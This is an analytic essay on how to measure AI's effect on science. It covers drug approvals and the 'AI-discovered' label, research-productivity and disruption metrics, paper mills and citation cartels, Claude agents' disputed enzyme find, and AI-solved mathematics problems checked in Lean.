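AI has shortened the design stage for some projects. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, Insilico Medicine, a company founded to find drugs with AI, named 22 candidates for animal tests, each 12 to 18 months after starting the project. The usual time is two and a half to four years.

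Suppose a company began a project in January 2026 and had a candidate drug after 12 months. A year of animal tests, six months each for phases I and II, a one-year phase III and an eight-month review, with no gaps, would lead to an approval in September 2030. Few drugs move that fast. With 15 months for design, 18 months of animal tests, one, two and three years for phases I, II and III, and a year for review, the approval would come in late 2035. On the slower schedule, drugs from projects that began in 2022 would reach the market around the end of 2031.

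IQVIA forecasts, based on drugs already in late trials, that companies will launch 350 to 400 new substances worldwide over the next five years, compared with 388 over the last five. AI is therefore unlikely to noticeably raise the number of approvals before the early 2030s, unless it also shortens the trials.

Faster drug design alone would raise the number of approvals only temporarily. At a baseline of 47 approvals a year, finishing every project two years sooner would bring forward about 94 approvals. Spread over a ten-year changeover, that is about nine extra a year, after which the rate would return to 47. A lasting rise would require companies to start more projects or fail less often.

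### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

Insilico's rentosertib has the strongest claim to be an AI drug, because AI chose the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. It entered phase I trials in 2022, about 30 months after the company identified the target.

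In the phase IIa trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, doctors at 21 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. But each group had only about 18 people, and the margins of error overlap. They ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo.

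Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase III trial. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks each, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). If enrolment takes until late 2027, the last patients will finish in late 2028, and Chinese regulators could approve the drug in 2029 or 2030. That would be about ten years after the company found the target, even though the drug was designed unusually fast. The FDA's count would not include an approval in China.

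Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to market. In a phase III trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib, a rival pill, according to Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that the trials included nearly 3,000 people and that the FDA has given the application priority review. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, expects a decision in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

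Whether an approval would count as the first for AI is disputed. Nimbus, the American company that discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation together with machine learning. Its target, an enzyme called TYK2, was already well known, and deucravacitinib acts on it too. The date of the first AI-discovered drug depends on the definition:

| What counts as AI-discovered | Leading example | First approval |
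|---|---|---|
| AI chose the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | 2029 or later, in China |
| Computation, including machine learning, designed the molecule for a known target | Zasocitinib | Possibly March 2027 |
| AI found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for COVID-19 | May 2022 |
| The developer used AI at some point | Probably most recent drugs | Already happened |

The London company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19 in February 2020. The FDA approved that use two years later. The approval did not add to the count of novel drugs, because baricitinib was already on the market.

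Companies have a commercial reason to apply the label "AI-discovered" loosely when a drug succeeds, and some reason to drop it when one fails, so a milestone based on AI-discovered drugs would need a list of candidates fixed before the results came in. Several such drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion ended work on REC-994 after trials showed little benefit, BenevolentAI dismissed staff when its lead drug did not work, and Exscientia stopped a cancer drug after a competitor's data looked poor. Isomorphic Labs, the Google DeepMind spin-off that builds on the protein-structure program AlphaFold, had not dosed a patient by mid-2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026).

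### How approvals can rise without better medicine

A company can get a drug approved sooner by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or cholesterol, instead of waiting for the outcomes patients care about, such as survival or symptoms. The FDA could approve enlicitide in July 2026 to reduce LDL cholesterol because decades of trials show that lowering it prevents heart attacks. In the same month it approved atacicept to reduce protein in the urine of people with a kidney disease, which is a less certain sign that their kidneys will last longer.

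Surrogate endpoints have also been badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a later placebo-controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. A drug company that can choose its endpoint is in a similar position to an AI developer that can choose its benchmark.

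Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known recent case. In March 2019 the company stopped two almost identical phase III trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. With more data, one trial showed that the high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 per cent, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, but the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could be the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

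The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, because the drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help them. In the drug's trials, about four in ten patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, paid for the drug only in trials, few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The count of 50 novel drugs approved in 2021 still includes it.

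Amyloid turned out to be a better surrogate than the critics feared. In a later trial, lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, a difference of only 0.45 points on the same scale. Aducanumab may therefore have helped some patients a little, but it would have added one to the approval count even if it had helped nobody.

Incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases also raise the count. American law gives companies tax credits and seven years without competition for developing an "orphan" drug, usually one for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025, 25 had orphan status (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). In August and September 2026, the FDA approved two drugs for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, which turns muscle into bone and affects about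 one person in a million. Each adds as much to the count as orforglipron, an obesity pill that the FDA approved in April and that tens of millions of Americans could take.

Some entries on the list are barely new. The 2026 list includes bevacizumab for a common cause of blindness, although the FDA first approved it for cancer in 2004 and eye doctors had injected it for years. It also includes two weekly insulins and three substances that help doctors read scans. The FDA says it classifies some drugs as new for administrative purposes when they closely resemble older ones. Totals also differ by source, with IQVIA finding 53 new substances launched in the United States in 2025, against the FDA's 46 approvals.

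Faster reviews also add approvals, but only once. A standard FDA review of a new drug takes about a year from the application, and a priority review takes about eight months. In 2025 the agency launched a voucher scheme that aims for one or two months. At the recent rate, each month cut from every review would bring forward about four approvals. Cutting six months from every review would raise that year's count by about 23, the biggest rise since 2017, even without any additional drugs in development. AI could cause such a jump by helping the agency read applications faster, but the medicines would be the same.

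### Health gained per drug

Health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in which illness halves someone's quality of life counts as 0.5. They calculate a drug's total benefit by multiplying the average gain per patient by the number of patients.

Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Lancet* the health gains from new drugs that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended between 2000 and 2020. About 19.8 million patients gained 3.75 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or 0.19 each, equivalent to roughly ten weeks of full health. The drugs cost the health service about £75 billion. Naci and colleagues estimated that spending the same money on existing care would have produced 5 million QALYs. On that estimate, the spending on new drugs left the population worse off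 overall, even if every drug helped the patients who received it.

Approved drugs also differ widely in their rated therapeutic value. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2020) collected independent bodies' ratings of 267 drugs that the FDA approved between 2007 and 2017. Only 31 per cent were rated as having high therapeutic value. The share was 45 per cent for drugs in the FDA's faster programmes and 13 per cent for the rest, so the agency does seem to pick out better drugs for these programmes.

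QALYs have weaknesses as a milestone. Calculating them takes years of prescription data, and the gain per patient often comes from a manufacturer's model that extrapolates from a short trial. A company could influence that estimate more easily than it could influence a death rate. Total QALYs would still reflect an advance that might not show up in the approval count. If ten ordinary drugs each added 0.19 QALYs per person for 100,000 people, they would add 190,000 in total. One drug that gave two healthy years to each of a million people would add 2 million, but would count as a single FDA approval.

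## The volume of scientific papers and discoveries

Scientists can publish a paper long before anyone knows whether its findings matter. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University described a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* and mentioned a stretch of repeated DNA beside it whose purpose they did not know. Twenty years later biologists showed that such repeats, by then called CRISPR, belong to a bacterial defence against viruses. In 2012 researchers turned that defence into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, and in December 2023 the FDA approved the first treatment made with it, for sickle-cell disease.

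Research statistics would have recorded these steps very unevenly. The 1987 article counted as one paper that year, like any other. Citations could reveal its importance only after other researchers had worked out what the repeats were for. Patents came with the editing tool, 25 years after the first paper, and patients benefited 11 years after that.

The number of papers also grows quickly without AI. *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) estimates that output grows 4.1 per cent a year over the long run, doubling about every 17 years. On that trend, scientists would publish twice as many papers in 2043 as in 2026 even if AI made no difference.

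### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists can avoid counting papers by measuring how fast research improves something useful. Nick Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity this way:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate can be measured for crop yields, the density of computer chips or the whole economy's total factor productivity. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. A company that spends $1 billion on research when skilled workers earn $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers, even if much of the money goes on equipment.

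Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35 per cent growth a year. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. If the number of researchers in 1971 is set to 1, research productivity fell from 35 to 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9, a decline of about 6.8 per cent a year that halved it every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, they find that research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, because 23 times as many effective researchers now produce slower growth. Scannell's count of new drugs per billion dollars is a similar measure and fell at a similar rate until about 2010.

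The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, so doubling it meant adding 2,300 more. By 2014 a large chip had about 5 billion, and the last doubling had added 2.5 billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research became roughly 60,000 times more productive. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that total factor productivity has also risen by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, in which case a falling growth rate doesn't indicate a problem. Percentages are still a suitable measure of how quickly people get richer, but when progress is measured that way, "harder to find" means that each idea has to improve on a larger base.

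If AI reversed the long, steady decline in research productivity, the change would be easier to notice than a rise in the number of papers. It would still appear slowly, like any change in growth figures. Research productivity also counts money spent on AI as research effort. Suppose a chip company doubles its research budget to pay for AI computing and its chips improve by 50 per cent a year instead of 35. Its research productivity falls by 29 per cent, from 35 to 25 (50 ÷ 2), even though discovery has sped up. Anyone using research productivity as a milestone would also have to look at growth.

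### The dispute over disruptive papers

Another way to look past the number of papers is to ask whether each one changes what scientists do next. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later authors cited them. If a paper displaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it was built on. The score is

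(A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only its references. With A at 50, B at 20 and C at 30, the score is 0.3. With A at 10 and B at 60, it is −0.5, which suggests a paper that consolidated its field. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field of science they examined.

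Critics think much of the fall comes from how scientists cite and how databases record citations. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. A later paper is more likely to cite at least one work from a longer list, which raises B and C and lowers the score even if science itself has not changed. Vincent Holst and colleagues found a problem with missing data in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). When a database has no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has any citations. These gaps are most common in old records, and Holst and colleagues report that the decline largely disappears without the gaps. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a decline remains after they adjust for the missing references.

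That argument is unsettled, and AI could distort the score in a new way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that authors who write with language models cite younger and less-cited work. Few later papers will cite those references, so B and C should shrink, and papers written with language models should look more disruptive regardless of their content.

### Researchers who adopted AI

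The largest study of AI's effect on scientists' output is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and checked its results against experts' labels. It identified about 311,000 papers (0.75 per cent) that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

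The field as a whole did less well. Hao and colleagues placed each paper on a map where papers with similar content lie close together, drew samples of AI and non-AI papers, and measured how much of the map each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. The popularity and funding of a topic did not explain the clustering. Scientists apply AI where data are plentiful, so they work on the same topics.

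The threefold difference can't all be attributed to AI, because scientists who took up machine learning early probably had more money, better collaborators or better-stocked laboratories. Hao and colleagues still find a gap when they compare scientists with similar early careers, which removes some of this bias, but those scientists could differ in ambition. Most of the period studied also predates language models, so the results mainly reflect the use of specialised tools such as image classifiers.

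*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links the use of AI to more novel papers and more citations, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers use it. Papers that adapt AI to a field's problems score especially well on citations and on the novelty of what they study. These findings are compatible with the narrowing of research. A thousand laboratories could each combine a new method with a well-known dataset, and every paper would be novel in its way, but together they would cover only a small part of the field.

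For language models, the evidence comes mainly from preprints, papers posted online before peer review. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* draws on 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer-review reports. Scientists' output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent after they began drafting with language models, depending on their field and background. People who had struggled to write in English may have finished papers they would otherwise have abandoned, which would be a real gain but not an increase in discoveries.

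Language models have also made prose a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. Complex prose used to go with better papers, perhaps because it took skill and effort. The same study finds that with language models the relationship has reversed, and journals now receive many elaborate manuscripts with little in them. Editors who could once reject a weak paper in two minutes because it was badly written now have to read its methods. More submissions and slower reading add to the load on peer review, which is supposed to identify the papers that contain discoveries.

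### What scientists do with the time they save

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, examined the research process itself using three sources. The first was a sample of 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, which the researchers filtered down to work messages, then to occupations where research is common, then to messages that look scientific. The second was an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models for tasks such as predicting protein structures or the weather, and the third was a survey of more than 600 scientists.

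Scientists account for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. They mostly use language models for analysis, coding and drafting, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own field. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. They say it saves them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

Researchers who save time by using AI spend part of it checking the outputs. Codreanu told Scientific American that 89 per cent of them spend more than a tenth of the time they save on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours a week (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). About 44 per cent of the 637 respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as experiments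 and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions.

Saving researchers time might yield few extra discoveries if they can't test more hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number its members think of from 11 to 20. The laboratory still tests ten, so its backlog grows by ten a month instead of one. Its discoveries increase only if the longer list lets it choose better hypotheses to test. If one in ten used to be right and AI helps pick a set in which two in ten are right, discoveries double with no extra experiments. If AI doesn't help with ranking, discoveries stay the same. Mathematicians mostly avoid this problem because they can check a proof without a laboratory.

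Automating the experiments would remove the limit. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder with animals.

The survey's weaknesses would tend to make it overstate the time AI saves. Its respondents came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. People estimate their own time savings imprecisely, and Google, which ran the study, sells the tool. The finding that backlogs grew is more persuasive because Google had little to gain from reporting it, though most respondents did not say their own backlog had grown.

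Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes a case that suggests AI can rank ideas well. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, which returned five explanations within two days. The top-ranked one was the team's own unpublished answer, that some of the genetic elements involved borrow tails from viruses to get into new host species. New Scientist reported in 2025 that Co-Scientist had also received a 2023 paper in which the team described the stealing of virus tails, so its last step to the answer was shorter than it first appeared. The result was impressive, but it did not add to the number of discoveries because the team already had the answer.

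### Inflating papers, citations and patents

Universities hire and promote people partly based on their publications, and some governments and hospitals pay people directly for publishing. This creates demand for paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made, often fabricated articles. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals, and retractions worldwide passed 10,000 that year. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that suspected paper-mill articles were doubling every year and a half, about ten times as fast as the literature as a whole.

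Researchers can inflate the number of papers without fabricating data. NHANES is an American health survey whose data anyone can download. If a team tests 400 pairs of unrelated measurements, such as a vitamin level and a disease, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 20 will look significant by chance, enough for 20 papers. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted formulaic NHANES papers that each linked one factor to one condition, and found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 by early October. Of 28 such claims about depression, only 13 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools contributed to the surge but could not prove it.

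Citations are open to the same kind of pressure. The publishing analyst Phil Davis documented a clear case in *The Emergence of a Citation Cartel* (2012). A journal's impact factor for 2010 is the number of times papers published in 2010 cited its articles from 2008 and 2009, divided by the number of those articles. *Cell Transplantation* had 255 such articles and 1,582 citations, which gave it an impact factor of 6.2. But 445 of those citations came from a single review in *Medical Science Monitor*, and 96 came from a second review elsewhere.

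| *Cell Transplantation*, 2010 | Citations | Articles | Impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,582 | 255 | 6.20 |
| Without the review in *Medical Science Monitor* | 1,137 | 255 | 4.46 |
| Without either review | 1,041 | 255 | 4.08 |

Two articles therefore raised the figure by half. The first review had four authors, three of whom sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. All the cited articles existed and appeared in the reference list. A language model can draft a review with 400 references in minutes, so a scheme like this would take much less effort today.

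Government subsidies have inflated patent counts. Chinese local authorities paid companies and universities to file applications, and where the payment exceeded the fees, an applicant could profit from a worthless invention. In 2021 China's patent office told local authorities to stop subsidising applications by the middle of that year and to phase out other patent subsidies by 2025. A laboratory that wanted to show its AI was inventive could likewise raise the count by paying the filing fees itself.

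### Tracing inventions back to research

Tracing useful inventions back to the research behind them avoids counting worthless papers. The American government tried this in the 1960s to find out which kinds of research had proved useful.

Project Hindsight, a Department of Defense study, examined 20 weapons systems and identified about 700 steps, or "events", that had made them possible. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science, and almost all of that science had a practical purpose. Only 0.3 per cent of the events, or about two, came from research done with no application in mind. A reader might well have concluded that the military should stop paying for basic research.

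The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, called TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). In 1968 its team at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced the histories of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. Of some 340 events in these histories, about 70 per cent were research with no application in mind, 20 per cent were research with a practical purpose, and 10 per cent were development.

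Hindsight looked back about 20 years, to the end of the Second World War, while TRACES looked back 50 years or more. In the TRACES histories, basic research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, which is earlier than Hindsight looked. A 20-year search back from the CRISPR editing tool of 2012 would reach only 1992 and miss Ishino's paper.

The two studies would still have disagreed somewhat if they had covered equal periods. A weapon is mostly engineering, while TRACES examined only five cases, all with rich scientific histories. Each sponsor also had an interest in the answer it got. Both studies weighted every event equally, and neither could establish whether someone else would soon have taken the same step if the original researchers had not.

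Historians of AI in science will also have to choose how far back to look. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out and shared since 1971. A 2035 study covering the ten years before a new drug might credit AlphaFold and its successors, while one covering 60 years would also include the work of thousands of crystallographers.

### The disputed enzyme system

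Credit can be hard to assign even when a finding is days old and a computer has logged every step. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists" in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 agents, each a copy of Claude working on a task by itself, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

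One of the 20 was ART, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a previously known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a long row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. It caused excitement because its layout resembles that of CRISPR. Anthropic's biologists showed that the virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA during infection, so the repeats probably have a function. That function is unknown, and the biologists have not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active.

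Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this, but had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it to write and code. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies.

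*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, documents some of that guidance. The team chose reverse transcriptases as the test case. These enzymes often sit beside partner genes and unusual RNAs, so an expert would expect to find something odd there. The search ran without human intervention, but afterwards the team directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and called the systems good at "grunt work" under expert direction.

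There is also good evidence for Claude's part, with records more detailed than those of most human discoveries. Yoon and colleagues kept transcripts that show an agent reading the DNA and noticing the repeats directly. They also traced this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery lies in working out what it does. By that standard Ishino did not discover CRISPR in 1987 either, though historians now start the story there. A tally of AI discoveries would have to choose among several rules:

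| Rule for counting | What the find adds in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Papers posted | One preprint |
| First public description of the repeats | One discovery, credited to Anthropic |
| First to notice the repeats | None for AI, if Mestre's drafts match |
| Systems whose function scientists understand | None yet |

Mestre's dated drafts could show who noticed the repeats first, but not how much difference the agents made, which depends on when his team would have published. The agents brought the finding forward by a few months if his team was that close to publishing, but perhaps by years if the team had run out of money or interest. Repeating the search on enzyme families that Anthropic's biologists know little about would better test what the agents can do alone, because the choice of where to look would depend less on human expertise.

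## Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians argue much less than biologists about when something counts as discovered. A famous open problem is a precise statement, and it is solved when somebody proves or disproves it. The number of famous problems solved in a year is therefore a usable outcome measure, and in 2026 it changed more abruptly than any figure for growth, jobs or drug approvals.

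In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months before the analysis appeared in December, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

At that record pace, mathematicians would have resolved about two of these problems in six months, so the recent rate is 16 times the old maximum. They solved at most 31 in 34 years, or less than one a year, so the recent rate is at least 70 times the average. Chance cannot explain this increase, because if solutions arrived independently at an average of two per half-year, the probability of six or more in one half-year would be only one in 60. The change is obvious without statistics, unlike a modest rise in drug approvals.

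### Weak points in the count

Counting mentions measures how famous a problem is. A problem gets more mentions if it is old, belongs to a large field, or is assumed by many other theorems, so a deep question in a small field may rank low. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tries to rank by importance. Language models compare problems in pairs, and a statistical model turns the results into a ranking. ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus, and some of the language models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to solve the problems. The surge also appears in this list, since a single OpenAI release in October contained apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

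Deciding what counts as "resolved" also takes judgment. The October release covered 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues break it down like this:

| OpenAI's October release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems the model tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| – solved in full | 63% |
| – solved in special cases | 27% |
| – disproved by a counterexample | 78 (21%) |
| – with a complete computer-checked proof | 42% |
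| Proofs withdrawn in the first days | 3 |
| Proofs repaired in the first days | 14 |

A generous count would be over 40 per cent higher than a strict one. The results also depend on one another. For example, one paper relies on two others from the same release to show that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions (a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900). One good idea can therefore solve several problems on a list, though this was also true in earlier decades.

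djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some people had suspected that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by search alone. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, and a computer can discover that it fails at 40 by checking each value in turn.

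The list is also finite. Of the top 100 problems, 68 remain, and at the recent pace they would all be solved in little more than a year. The count of newly solved problems would then fall to zero however capable AI had become, much as a benchmark saturates. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, thinks there is a real shortage of worthwhile problems even though anyone can invent new ones. Tao (2026) compares it to a country that runs out of drinking water beside an ocean. For example, nobody knows the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but finding it would teach mathematicians nothing.

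### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing out theorems and every step of their proofs. A small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or previously accepted results. A reader can trust an accepted proof without following it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number there is a larger *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime, as 11 and 13 are. If someone typed "or" instead of "and" in the Lean statement, it would follow immediately from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

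This check is usually short. OpenAI's October release included a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. The proof fills 199 pages on paper, but Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for tricks.

About 60 per cent of the October results have Lean formalisations, according to 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). The figure of 42 per cent probably differs because it covers only complete proofs. Readers have to check the other results by eye. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of its results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

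### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. Their positions determine how evenly the primes are spread, and therefore how far the number of primes below any *x* can be from the estimate given by a good formula mathematicians already have.

Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie in a strip around Riemann's line, but they could exclude them only from a sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's October theorem excluded them from a quarter of the strip. It limits the error in the estimated number of primes below *x* to roughly *x* to the power 7/8, and the full hypothesis would lower that to roughly the square root of *x*. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. The theorem allows the estimate to be off by around 100 trillion, and the full hypothesis would allow an error of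 around 100 million.

Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined anyone proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Six weeks after that result, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with internal Claude models. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that he posted millions of lines of Lean code and a short statement but no paper, because the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), computers can check the proof but people cannot read it.

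Alpöge worked with Claude on one proof, relying on definitions, a language (Lean) and a library that many people had developed over years. OpenAI's model wrote the other proof as a conventional paper. The paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

Other October results also built on human techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric object with one from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that had applied it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could not be further apart. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

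### Attribution, speed and selection

A rise in the number of solved problems is easier to attribute to AI than a change in a death rate. The historical pace is known, and the number of mathematicians did not grow sharply in the summer of 2026, so AI is the only plausible explanation for a 16-fold jump.

A proof can appear almost as soon as an AI system is able to produce it, because it needs no customers, regulators or factories. OpenAI put 722 papers online in one day. Both its model and the Claude models that Alpöge used were unreleased, so the proofs showed the public what these systems could do before anyone could buy access to them. Milestones in sales or productivity cannot provide such early evidence.

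Nobody can fake a Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem, but companies decide which problems to attack, how much to spend and which attempts to publish. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried in October. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, presumably on different problems. Readers cannot work out the success rate from a list of solved problems unless they also know the number of attempts.

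Cost estimates can also be too low if they leave out failed attempts. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens for ten results it published in August would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each October result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. OpenAI did not find the zeta function theorem by its standard procedure, and that result probably cost far more.

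A list drawn up in advance by an outsider, like djbinder's, prevents companies from reporting only the problems that suited them, but it also gives them specific problems to work on. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes that anyone can now paste an open problem into a chatbot, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two, and that publishing a list of open problems makes one's field a target.

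### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that language models had solved important open problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

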